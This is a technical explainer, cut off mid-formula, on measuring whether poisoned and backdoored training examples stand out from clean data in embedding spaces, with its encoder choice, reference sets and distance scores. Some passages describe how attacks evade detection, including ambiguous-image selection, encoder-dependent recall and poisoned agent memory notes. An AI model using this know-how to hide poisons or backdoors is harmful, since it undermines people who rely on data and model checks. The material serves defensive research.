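# Measuring whether poisoned training data looks clean in an encoder's embedding space

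## Poisoned data and what it means for it to look clean

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts or alters some of the examples, and someone else unknowingly trains the model on them. Training data often comes from web scrapes, crowd workers or customer records, and few people read it through, so poisoned examples mostly have to look ordinary enough to get past automatic filters. Researchers often test this by running clean and poisoned examples through a neural network that turns each one into a list of numbers, then checking whether the poisoned examples fall among the clean ones or apart from them.

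### A backdoor in a photo classifier

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one attack, they took pictures of planes, turned a single pixel near the bottom right grey, labelled the pictures "bird" and added them to the training set. As few as 250 such images were enough for an attack of this kind. The trained network gave the attacker's label to close to 90% of test images with the altered pixel. It still classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a network trained on clean data does, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

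Each of those 250 images is a *poisoned example*, or *poison*: a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the trained model does. The grey pixel is the *trigger*, and the hidden behaviour it activates is the *backdoor*. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here close to 90%. The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned, here about 0.5%. Tran and colleagues report 5% because they divide by the number of images with one label, so it helps to check which denominator a paper uses.

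Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, put the set-up in symbols. The clean training set holds $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its label. The attacker controls $p$ of them, with indices in a set $J$, and the victim trains on

$$(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i) = \begin{cases} (T(x_i),\ L(x_i, y_i)) & \text{if } i \in J \\ (x_i,\ y_i) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

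where $T$ plants the trigger and $L$ chooses the label. The poisoning rate is $p/n$. If the attacker wants the label $t$, the ASR is the probability that the trained model outputs $t$ when it receives $T(x)$ for a fresh test input $x$.

In a *dirty-label* attack, $L$ returns $t$ whatever the picture shows, so the label is wrong for the content. In a *clean-label* attack, $L$ returns the true label, and the attacker can manipulate only the content. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that wrong labels make detection easier, which is why some attackers stopped using them. A dirty-label poison may or may not look ordinary, depending on which clean images it is compared with. For example, a plane with one grey pixel that is labelled "bird" looks ordinary among clean planes but odd among clean birds.

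A trigger can be an object in an image or a string of text, not only a pattern of pixels. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, put a note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. They also added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled those negative. Poisoning rates can be much lower than half a percent. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, reached an ASR of 50% with 300 poisons among 3 million captioned images. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. With three poisons in the same 3 million images, they made a model misclassify one preselected image 40% of the time.

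### Embeddings, and why nearness stands for likeness

An *encoder* is a network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector of fixed length called its *embedding*. The numbers in the vector are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, so one can measure how far apart two embeddings are. The usual measures are straight-line distance and cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

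Raw pixel values are also coordinates, but they work poorly for this purpose because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes nearly all of them. An encoder learns more useful distances during training. Carlini and Terzis describe contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of similar objects together and pushes those of dissimilar objects apart. CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders for images and text, was trained on captioned pictures to raise the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lower its similarity to other captions.

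Carlini and Terzis compared pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and found that the probability of two photographs sharing a label rose roughly exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. Distance between embeddings is therefore a fair measure of how alike two images are, but only in the ways that training rewarded. Training an encoder to match pictures to captions, for example, does little to make its embeddings sensitive to a single grey pixel.

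An attacker can also cause embeddings to be close together. Carlini and Terzis aimed their 300 poisons at the encoder itself, and after it trained on them, any two images with the trigger patch had a similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. It therefore matters whether embeddings come from the *victim model*, which trains on the poisoned data and whose internal features can be inspected, or from a *frozen encoder*, which is pretrained and not updated on the data under inspection. Only the victim model has had the chance to learn the trigger from that data.

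### Where the idea of separation came from

Two defences from 2018 introduced the practice of looking for poisons in an embedding space, and both used the victim model's own internal representations. Tran and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images were thoroughly mixed at the pixel level but separate in the network's learned features. Chen and colleagues sorted the activations for each label into two clusters, and in more than 99% of cases the poisons fell into a different cluster from the clean data.

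Tran and colleagues argue that a trigger predicts the label by itself, so training amplifies whatever signal it leaves in the features. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the network uses different features to reach the same label. A real speed-limit sign gets that label because of its speed-limit features, whereas a stop sign with a note on it gets the label because of its stop-sign features together with the note. Qi and colleagues later named the general expectation that poisoned and clean examples separate in latent space the *latent separability assumption*.

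Papers on attacks then began to present the lack of separation between poisoned and clean data as a strength. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported that, for most pairs of labels, the method of Tran and colleagues found none of the 100 poisons in a set of 800 images, and attributed this to how little the two groups separated. *IPBA* (2025), an attack on models that several parties train jointly, includes a plot where poisons and clean data form a single cluster, and presents it as proof of "optimal stealthiness in the latent space". *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) has a similar plot for a network that predicts how a simulated body will move.

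Plots of this kind are weak evidence. The plots in both recent papers use principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. A small group of poisons can lie apart from the clean data along one of the dropped directions.

Defenders also still use this idea. *SAGE* (2026) cleans a training set by comparing examples with a small verified sample, relying on the stated assumption that poisons occupy related regions of feature space. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters poisons with pretrained image and text encoders, and whether it catches some attacks depends on the choice of encoder.

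### Three places where evidence can appear

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence a backdoor leaves into three spaces, a division Xu and colleagues had also used.

| Space | What one compares | What one needs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An example before and after the attacker adds the trigger | Clean examples and the trigger |
| Feature | The victim model's internal vectors for clean and for triggered or poisoned examples | Clean examples, the trigger or the poisons, and access to the model's activations |
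| Parameter | The weights and channels of the model, for signs that a few of them carry the backdoor | The weights; for some measures also clean data and the trigger |

In the example of the plane with the grey pixel, a single backdoor shows up differently in each space. In input space, it is one changed pixel, which a person would probably take for a bit of cloud. In feature space, it is a group of vectors separate from those of the real birds. In parameter space, it might be a handful of channels that respond strongly to that pixel and have a large effect on the output. Xu and colleagues describe how attackers moved from visible patches to triggers that no human inspector would notice, and then, once defenders began examining features, to attacks that blend in there as well. They suspect that a fainter trigger needs stronger internal features to work, which would explain why some invisible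 triggers stand out more inside the model than crude patches do.

A frozen encoder's embedding space is a feature space in a looser sense. Tajalli and colleagues measure the features of the backdoored model, which has learned to respond to the trigger. Training has not amplified the trigger in a frozen encoder, so the reasons Tran and Chen gave for expecting separation do not carry over directly. If poisons do separate there, it is because they differ from clean data in some way the encoder already represented.

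### Undetectability and footprints

Researchers use "stealthy" in several senses. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found it applied both to poisons that are hard to detect and to attacks that need only a small fraction of the data. Others use it to mean that the model behaves normally on clean inputs, or that the poisons carry correct labels. The plane attack is stealthy in that it uses few poisons and leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged, but its poisons carry incorrect labels. Fendley and colleagues propose treating resistance to detection as a separate category, divided into *input stealthiness*, for the poisoned data, and *model stealthiness*, for the trained model.

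Tajalli and colleagues make a distinction that matters more for measurement, between *latent stealthiness* and a *footprint*. An attacker would like to claim latent stealthiness, meaning that a backdoored system is hard to tell from a benign one under any relevant inspection. Nobody can observe this, because no finite list of metrics, visual checks and defences covers every way of looking. "Latent" here means unobservable, whereas in "latent space" and "latent separability" it refers to a network's internal vectors. A footprint is an observable, measurable difference between clean and poisoned data or models in a stated space.

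A large footprint refutes a claim that an attack is undetectable, but a small one shows only that one measure detected little in one space. Another measure may detect much more. In the paper's own experiments, attacks with small footprints in one space often left large ones elsewhere. A small footprint may also mean that the attack failed, since a backdoor that never took hold leaves few traces, so the footprint needs to be read alongside the ASR. Similarly, an attack that evades one defence may still leave a footprint which that defence does not use.

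*Representation-level stealthiness* is how hard it is to tell poisoned examples from clean ones using only their embeddings. It depends on the encoder, the clean examples used for comparison and the scoring method.

### One poison or the whole set

Embeddings can be used to test whether a single poison stands out from the clean data, or whether the set of poisons differs from the clean set. Much confusion comes from testing one and reporting the result as an answer to the other.

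Tran and colleagues' measurements show that poisons can look clean individually but stand out when the whole collection is analysed. They took 5,000 clean images and 500 poisons and computed the length of each feature vector, which depends only on that example. The lengths of the two groups overlapped substantially. They then used the whole collection to find the direction in which it varied most, and measured how far each example lay along it. This separated the groups clearly. In their experiment with planes labelled as birds, adding the poisons barely changed the length of the average vector (78.75 before, 78.86 after), but the top singular value, which measures the spread along the main direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

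A set of poisons can differ from clean data even when each poison is more typical than most clean examples. If 250 poisons sit in one tight cluster near the centre of the clean data, an outlier filter would remove them last, but such a tight cluster is plainly unnatural.

Poisoned images can be hard to pick out individually even when they are easy to distinguish from clean images as a group. Suppose that one feature of the embedding follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for 5,000 clean images, and the same curve shifted up by 0.5 for 250 poisons. A filter that discards everything above 2 would be close to useless, because it would remove only about 17 poisons, along with about 114 clean images. But the average of the 250 poisons lies about eight standard errors from the clean average (a standard error is the typical chance variation in an average), so comparing the two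 sets would clearly show that they have different distributions.

That comparison requires knowing which images are poisoned. The researcher who made the poisons knows this, but a defender has only the full set of 5,250 images, whose average is about 0.024 above the clean average. Even if the defender knew the true clean average, this difference is less than two standard errors and hard to tell from chance.

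## Choosing the encoder and the clean reference set

To compare a suspect example with clean data, a researcher chooses an encoder and one of its layers, reduces that layer's output to a single vector, and usually rescales the vector to a standard length. They then pick the clean examples for the *reference set* and compute a score. Each of these choices can make the same poison look ordinary or strange, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what they were.

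### From an example to a single vector

Most image encoders expect pictures of a fixed size, so researchers first resize the images and often crop them. Cropping can cut off a trigger near the edge, and shrinking can blur a small one. Clean and poisoned images need identical processing. If a researcher saves only the poisoned images in a compressed format, the encoder may separate the two groups because of the compression rather than the attack.

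A researcher could take the vector from any layer of a network. Early layers generally keep more fine texture, and late layers keep more of what distinguishes one category from another. The usual choice is the penultimate layer, just before the output. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, looked for wrong labels in CIFAR-10 using several sets of features: 64 numbers per image from the penultimate layer of a small classifier, and 384 or 768 from two sizes of DINOv2, a public image encoder.

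The encoder's training objective also matters. Training a classifier rewards features that a flat boundary can divide into classes, but similar images may still be far apart. *SAGE* therefore trains its own encoder on a separate image collection instead of using a ready-made one, with an objective that directly rewards placing images with the same label near each other.

Many encoders produce one vector for each patch of an image or each token (a word or part of a word) of a text. *Pooling* combines these into one vector, most simply by averaging, which can hide a short trigger. If a one-token trigger changes only its own vector in a 200-token text, the average moves by 1/200 of that change. The real shift may be larger, because in most modern text encoders each token's vector also depends on the tokens around it.

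Most methods divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1. Straight-line distance and cosine similarity then give the same nearest neighbours. This step also removes differences in length from the comparison, so a poisoned example whose vector points in the usual direction but is twice the usual length would no longer stand out.

### Frozen encoder or victim model

A researcher can use a frozen encoder to test whether the poisons looked odd before anyone trained on them, or use the victim model's features to test whether training made them separable. The two tests can give different results for the same poisons.

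In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) found an early sign that an encoder's training method affects whether poisons look clean. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with one dirty-label and one clean-label attack, and trained two kinds of network on each poisoned set. One kind was trained with ordinary supervised learning, and the other with SimCLR, a *self-supervised* method that ignores labels and learns to give similar embeddings to randomly altered copies of the same image. The poisons formed a separate cluster in the supervised networks under both attacks, but lay close to clean images of their true class in the self-supervised networks.

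Huang and colleagues attribute the cluster to the labels. A supervised network learns to connect the trigger with the target label, which pulls the poisoned samples together. SimCLR trains without labels, so it can't make this connection, and its strong random alterations also damage the trigger pattern.

Their evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions, keeping near neighbours together but distorting larger distances. They also trained their self-supervised encoder on the poisoned images rather than using a frozen encoder from outside. An encoder trained on poisoned images can be compromised even without labels. Carlini and Terzis poisoned contrastive training itself, and the resulting encoder gave similar embeddings to images containing their trigger.

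Dey and Islam ran a more controlled comparison using FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images, so the trigger never appears in the training set. The attacker works out which wrong labels will push a model in the same direction as a conventional backdoor would. Of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, 1,500 were wrong, nearly all of them "cat" and most of them on photographs of dogs. The trained model classified about 95% of dog photographs with the trigger as cats.

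One of their scores is the share of an example's $k$ nearest neighbours that have a different label from its own:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{m_i}{k}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of those neighbours that share the label of example $i$. The example does not count as its own neighbour, and all labels come from the training set, even if they are wrong. A dog labelled "cat" should score high, because most of its neighbours are dogs labelled "dog".

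They kept the labels and the score fixed and changed only the features. The AUROC was 0.546 on the victim model's features, barely better than chance, and 0.967 on the smaller frozen DINOv2 encoder's. They then trained the same kind of network as the victim on the correct labels, and its features gave 0.995. A defender could not do this without knowing the correct labels, but the result shows that a small supervised classifier can learn good features for the task. The victim's features were poor because it had trained on the wrong labels, which moved the mislabelled dogs' embeddings to fit those labels.

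Other scores work better on the victim's features. Activation clustering, the 2018 method of Chen and colleagues, divides the examples of each class into two groups without checking whether an example suits its label. Within the examples labelled "cat", Dey and Islam measured an AUROC of 0.903 for this method on the victim's features and 0.122 on DINOv2. (Below 0.5, poisons tend to score as less suspicious than clean examples.)

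These results are compatible. If training gathers the poisons into a group among the cats, clustering can find the group, but a check on neighbours' labels will fail because everything in the group is labelled "cat". DINOv2's embeddings had no such group, and the two clusters were nearly equal in size and unrelated to the poison. The mislabelled dogs were still among the other dogs, so the check on neighbours' labels found them.

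### Comparing an example with others that share its label

A dog labelled "cat", like the plane labelled "bird", is ordinary among all the images in a collection but an outlier among the cats. A *class-conditional* score compares each example only with clean examples of the same label. A whole-dataset score doesn't use labels, so it misses most dirty-label poisons. The dog's nearest neighbours are other dogs, and its distance to them is normal. A whole-dataset score can catch a dirty-label poison only if the trigger makes the image itself unusual, as a large bright patch might.

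FLIP is the extreme case because the attacker alters no images. A frozen encoder therefore produces the same 50,000 embeddings with and without the attack, so a score that ignores labels must be the same for the poisoned dataset and the clean one.

Besides counting neighbours, Dey and Islam compared each image with the average embedding of every class. If $f_i$ is the image's embedding and $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, both scaled to length 1, the score is

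$$s_i = \max_c \cos(f_i, \mu_c) - \cos(f_i, \mu_{\ell_i}),$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $\ell_i$ is the image's label in the training set. It measures how much better the best-fitting class explains the image than its own label does. About 92% of images scored exactly zero, because their own label already fitted best.

Class-conditional scores also miss some dirty-label poisons, because classes overlap. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could be relabelled as another and still share the new label with at least half of their neighbours. Of the 5,000 training images of dogs, 265 met this criterion when relabelled as cats, the highest count for any of the 90 ordered pairs of classes. No truck image met it when relabelled as a deer. How well these scores detect a dirty-label poison therefore depends partly on which two classes the attacker picks.

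Clean-label poisons usually pass both checks. A cat image with a faint trigger and the label "cat" looks ordinary both in the whole collection and among the cats. An important exception is some clean-label attacks in which the attacker slightly alters an image so that its embedding is close to that of a chosen target from another class. A person still sees a cat, but the image's neighbours in feature space may be dogs. *SAGE* describes Deep k-NN, a defence that flags examples whose label disagrees with the most common label among their neighbours, as a strong baseline against clean-label attacks.

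| Example | Compared with all clean data | Compared with clean data of the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with a small trigger, labelled "cat" | Ordinary | Usually an outlier |
| Cat with a small trigger, labelled "cat" | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Cat altered to embed among dogs, labelled "cat" | Ordinary | An outlier, if the encoder responds to the alteration |

When scores are conditioned on the label, they may not share a scale across classes. Dey and Islam found this with SPECTRE, a defence that estimates the normal spread of the victim's features separately for each class. Removing the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall caught only 23% of the poisons. All but one of the poisons were labelled "cat", but 2,372 of the removed images had other labels. Removing the same number of images from the "cat" class alone caught 80%, though a defender would not know which class to choose. Removing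 a fixed fraction of every class avoids the problem of scale, but it discards clean data from classes that contain no poison.

### How much the choice of encoder matters

Captioned images have no class labels, so a defender has to check whether the picture and the text belong together. *TraceGuard* does this by comparing each example with its ten nearest neighbours in the embeddings of a frozen image encoder and a frozen text encoder. It computes six features:

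- Neighbor Support from image to text: how similar the example's text is to the texts of its nearest images.
- Neighbor Support from text to image: how similar the example's image is to the images of its nearest texts.
- Neighbor Disagreement: how much the set of examples reached by going to image neighbours and then to their text neighbours differs from the set reached in the opposite order.
- Image-Text Support Gap: how much closer the example is to its neighbours in one medium than to the same neighbours in the other.
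- Text-Span Frequency: the share of the whole corpus that contains the most common short phrase in the example's text.
- Text-Span Erasure Gain: how much the image-to-text support rises when one phrase is deleted from the text.

*TraceGuard* ranks the examples by combinations of these features, looks for examples near the top of several rankings, and removes one set of suspected poisons. It was tested on 19 poisoned corpora, each with a different attack. Eight were for training models that match images and text, nine for fine-tuning models that write about images, and two reused poisons designed for image encoders. With the default encoder, CLIP ViT-B/32, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples.

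The experiments then changed only the encoder. The table gives the recall (the percentage of poisons removed) for some of the attacks. The last row gives means calculated from the published results for all 19 attacks.

| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | CLIP RN50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 100 | 100 | 1 | 61.7 | 10.3 |
| C² Attack | 99.6 | 0 | 99.6 | 20 | 0 |
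| MM-Poison | 99.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| TrojVLM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean of all 19 | 98 | 67 | 72 | 63 | 28 |

Switching the encoder from CLIP RN50 to CLIP ViT-B/16 cuts recall on BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1% and raises it on C² Attack from 0% to 99.58%. None of the four replacement encoders is the most sensitive across all attacks. For 15 of the 19 attacks, recall differs by more than 75 percentage points between the best and worst of the four.

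Recall and the number of clean examples removed stayed the same across the four replacements only for the TrojVLM, CorruptEncoder and VL-Trojan attacks. For TrojVLM and CorruptEncoder, the method removed every poison and no clean examples each time. A repeated phrase found only in the poisons would produce that result, and counting phrases would detect it without an encoder, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

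These swings probably overstate how much the embeddings differ. *TraceGuard* chooses one set of examples to remove, so a modest change in the rankings can make it choose a different set and miss nearly every poison. Its settings also stayed fixed when the encoder changed. A score that uses the whole ranking, such as AUROC, would show whether the poisons had moved among the clean examples or had only fallen outside the chosen set.

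A test on text shows how much the choice of encoder can matter, although the poisons were entries in the memory of AI agents, not training data. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies agents that store notes as embeddings and retrieve the notes closest to a user's query. An attacker plants notes designed to be retrieved, so the detector flags notes unusually close to recent queries, whereas most poison filters flag examples far from clean data. Its detection rate for the InjecMEM attack was 1.00 with the text encoder E5-Base and 0.00 with another, Para-MiniLM.

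The corresponding AUROCs were 0.946 and 0.645, so Para-MiniLM retained some signal, but none of the poisons crossed the threshold. Gowda used only five poisoned notes per attack in this comparison, so each note changes the detection rate by 0.2. For a different attack, AgentPoison, the detector caught all five with each of the six encoders tested when its threshold was set using queries that contained the trigger.

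A larger encoder of the same family may help. When Dey and Islam replaced the smaller DINOv2 with the larger one, the neighbour score's area under the precision–recall curve for dogs labelled "cat" rose from 0.35 to 0.52. This measure is high when the poisons are at the very top of the ranking, and random ordering would give about 0.03.

Low separation under one encoder is weak evidence that a poison would look clean under another. A researcher who wants to claim more should test several encoders from different families, preferably chosen before seeing any results, and report the results for all of them. Otherwise, the researcher could easily find an encoder that makes a new attack look well hidden or a new defence look effective.

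### Choosing the clean examples

The clean examples used to compute an AUROC should not also be in the reference set. A clean image in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so clean data looks too ordinary and poisons look too strange by comparison. The opposite error occurs if the reference set contains the original of a poisoned image. The plane with one grey pixel would then have the same plane without the pixel as a neighbour, and would look more ordinary than most clean planes.

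The reference set also has to resemble the clean part of the data under inspection. *TraceGuard* takes its neighbours from the suspect corpus, so its results depend on the mixture of sources. In tests on data without any poison, it removed 5% of the examples from CC3M, a collection of captioned images, when it processed CC3M alone, but 41% when CC3M made up a quarter of a mixture with other sources. More examples were removed because their neighbours had changed. A reference set from a different source than the training data could cause the same kind of false alarm.

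Class-conditional scores need a reference set with examples of every class. *SAGE* reports that the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. Some other defences assume 100 clean examples, others assume 1,000, and De-Pois assumes a fifth of the training data (10,000 images in CIFAR-10). The accuracy of De-Pois falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%.

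### When the reference set may contain poisons

A researcher who made the poisons can keep them out of the reference set, but a defender usually draws the set from the same untrusted source as the rest of the data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports how defences perform when the reference set contains a few poisons. One detector, which examines the frequency content of images, filtered out 99.95% of poisons when it had 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. I-BAU, a defence that repairs a model that already has a backdoor, left an attack success rate of about 13% with 1,000 clean images and 82% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned.

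Neither of these defences measures distances in a frozen encoder's space, where the effect of contamination depends on the score. Suppose a reference set contains 5,000 clean bird images and 250 poisons in one tight cluster. The poisons move the average embedding only about 5% of the way towards their cluster, so a score based on distance from the average changes little. But the 20 nearest neighbours of another poison from the same attack may all be poisons, so a score based on distance to neighbours would make it look ordinary.

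Averages can withstand heavier contamination. In the FLIP attack on dogs, about 23% of the images labelled "cat" were poisons, and Dey and Islam had no clean reference set, but their comparison with class averages still reached an AUROC of 0.951. Dropping the 20% of each class farthest from its average and recalculating the average raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.67 to 0.73. They did not test other percentages, and this trimming works only if the poisons lie far from the class they are labelled as.

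A poisoned reference set tends to hide poisons more than it raises false alarms. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies tests that compare a suspect's anomaly score with the scores of $m$ reference examples. If $r$ of them score at least as high as the suspect, its p-value is $(1 + r)/(m + 1)$, and a small p-value marks an outlier. With 99 reference examples and a cutoff of 0.05, the test flags a suspect only if at most four of them score at least as high. If five of the 99 are poisons with higher scores than the suspect, the suspect passes, even if it scores higher than every clean example.

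Deleting every reference example that looks like an outlier also removes rare clean examples, and the test may then flag similar clean data elsewhere. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* proposes having people check a limited number of the most suspicious examples, such as 50, and removing only those they confirm are outliers.

That plan depends on people recognising the poisons. Zeng and colleagues found that human inspectors spotted most wrong labels but did little better than random selection on clean-label poisons. *SAGE* reports that 48 professional annotators in that study missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons.

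Selecting the reference set automatically can be circular. If a defender chooses the examples with the lowest anomaly scores, the set will include any poisons that already look ordinary, which are the ones the defender most needs to find. Zeng and colleagues found that several existing automatic methods did worse than picking examples at random. Their alternative assumes that poisons follow a different pattern from clean data, and divides the data so that a model trained on one part performs as badly as possible on the other. They report that it selected poison-free reference sets under a wide range of attacks.

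*SAGE* instead uses known poisons. An expert inspects a small sample and marks each example as clean or poisoned. A weighted vote of that sample then classifies each remaining example, with the most similar examples counting most. In tests on CIFAR-10 with clean-label attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons while discarding less than 2% of the training data. The defender must first confirm some poisons in the dataset, which is hardest when they look clean.

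## Scoring one example by its distance from clean data

After choosing an encoder and a reference set, a researcher can score each suspect example by how unusual its embedding is compared with the clean data. The usual scores rest on different assumptions about the shape of the clean data, so a poisoned example can look ordinary under one score and extreme under another.

### Distance from the average

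The simplest scores compare an example with the average of the reference set. If $f$ is the suspect's embedding and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the reference embeddings, the average, or *centroid*, is $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i$. The two usual distances from it are

$$d_{\text{Euc}}(f) = \lVert f - \mu \rVert, \qquad d_{\cos}(f) = 1 - \frac{f \cdot \mu}{\lVert f \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. If every embedding has length 1, both put the examples in the same order, because

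$$\lVert f - \mu \rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert \mu \rVert^2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert \cos(f, \mu)$$

and only the last term differs between examples. Cosine distance breaks down if the researcher has already centred the data by subtracting $\mu$ from every embedding. The centroid is then at the origin, which has no direction, so there is no angle to measure.

Both distances work best when the clean data forms a single round cloud. Suppose half of the clean plane photographs show planes on a runway and half show planes in flight. Along some axis, the runway photographs cluster around −4 and the flight photographs around +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The centroid is at 0, where there are almost no clean photographs. A poison at 0 would get the lowest possible score, while a typical clean photograph would score 4.

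Some researchers use a distance of this kind to define stealth itself. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, measured how far a poison lies from the centre of the class the attacker is aiming for:

$$d_t(x) = \lVert \tilde{f}(T(x)) - \tilde{\mu}_t \rVert$$

Here $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger, $\tilde{f}$ gives the features of the backdoored victim model, and $\tilde{\mu}_t$ is the average of those features over the target class. A larger distance means the poison should be easier to detect.

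They found that images close to the centre of their own class in a clean model tended to be far from the target class once the trigger was added. They therefore chose ambiguous images, for which a clean model assigned nearly equal confidence to the true class and the target class.

Choosing ambiguous images helped against some defences more than others. The Blend attack, tested on CIFAR-10, mixes a faint picture into the whole image. After the defence of Tran and colleagues, 43.7% of triggered inputs still got the attacker's label when the images were chosen at random, compared with 55.7% when they were ambiguous. Against SCAn, which also looks for outliers in the model's features, switching from random to ambiguous images lowered the ASR from 84.4% to 78.3%. Part of that fall came from a weaker attack, since the ASR with no defence also dropped, from 89.7% to 86.5%.

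He et al. concede that it is hard to find one formal definition of stealth that suits every defence. Their example is Anti-Backdoor Learning, which relies on models learning poisons faster than clean data. A poison's distance from the target class barely predicts how fast a model will learn it. They therefore judged stealth in their experiments by how much each defence reduced the attack success rate.

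### Allowing for the spread of the clean data

Clean embeddings usually vary more in some directions than in others, and a large deviation means less in a direction where clean examples also vary widely. Mahalanobis distance allows for this by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the clean data, which records the variance along each axis and how the axes vary together:

$$d_{\text{Mah}}(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

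When the axes are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each deviation by the standard deviation on its axis before computing the ordinary distance.

Suppose clean data is centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The point (3, 0) is at Euclidean distance 3 but Mahalanobis distance 1, because it is one standard deviation from the centre. The point (0, 1.5) is at Euclidean distance 1.5 but Mahalanobis distance 3, so the two scores rank the points in opposite orders. Mahalanobis distance gives the more sensible ranking here. If the data follows a bell curve on each axis, about 32% of clean examples are at least as far out horizontally as (3, 0), but only about 0.3% are at least as far out vertically as (0, 1.5).

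The Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is difficult to get from few clean examples. Suppose there are 100 reference embeddings of 768 numbers each. After subtracting their average, these vectors span at most 99 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the other 669, so the matrix has no inverse. Even with somewhat more than 768 examples, the smallest estimated variances are too small, which exaggerates deviations in those directions.

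The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimated covariance $S$ with a perfectly round one:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\operatorname{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance per axis. The shrinkage $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible if the data varies at all, but too much shrinkage removes the information about how variance differs between directions. In the two-axis example, the variances are 9 and 0.25, which average 4.625, and shrinkage changes the Mahalanobis distances as follows.

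| Shrinkage $\lambda$ | Distance of (3, 0) | Distance of (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.81 |
| 0.37 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

The two points are equally far from the clean data at a shrinkage of about 0.37, and above that they rank in the same order as under Euclidean distance. A paper that reports Mahalanobis distances should therefore state how much shrinkage it used.

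Mahalanobis distance can also miss a shift confined to one direction when there are many dimensions. For Gaussian clean data in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which are 768 and about 39 when $d = 768$. A poisoned example that is typical except for a shift of three standard deviations along one direction has a squared distance only 9 higher on average, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of the squared distance.

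The same shift would stand out clearly if the researcher knew which direction to measure. Keeping only 20 dimensions would reduce the normal variation to about 6, so a shift of 9 would be noticeable, but only if the relevant direction were among those 20.

### Distance to nearby examples

A *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance $d_k(f)$ from the suspect to its $k$-th closest reference example. It doesn't assume that clean data has any particular shape. In the plane example, suppose there are 5,000 clean photographs and $k$ is 20. The 20th neighbour is about 1.35 away from the poison at 0, but about 0.01 away from a clean plane in the middle of either group. The poison is therefore an extreme outlier by this score, even though it matches the average perfectly.

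If $k$ is very small, one or two unusual reference examples can make a poison look ordinary. If $k$ is large, small groups of legitimate examples look suspicious. For instance, if the reference set contains only ten photographs of seaplanes, a clean seaplane's 20th neighbour has to be some other kind of plane.

Nearest-neighbour distances are also hard to compare between dense and sparse regions. Suppose clean deer photographs typically lie about 0.1 from their neighbours and clean truck photographs about 1.0 from theirs. A poison 0.6 from the nearest deer is well outside the deer cluster, but it scores lower than an ordinary truck.

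The *local outlier factor* (LOF) corrects for this by comparing an example's density with that of its neighbours. Write $N_k(p)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p$. The calculation has three steps:

$$\text{reach}_k(p, o) = \max\{d_k(o),\ \lVert p - o \rVert\}$$

$$\text{density}_k(p) = \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p, o) \right)^{-1}$$

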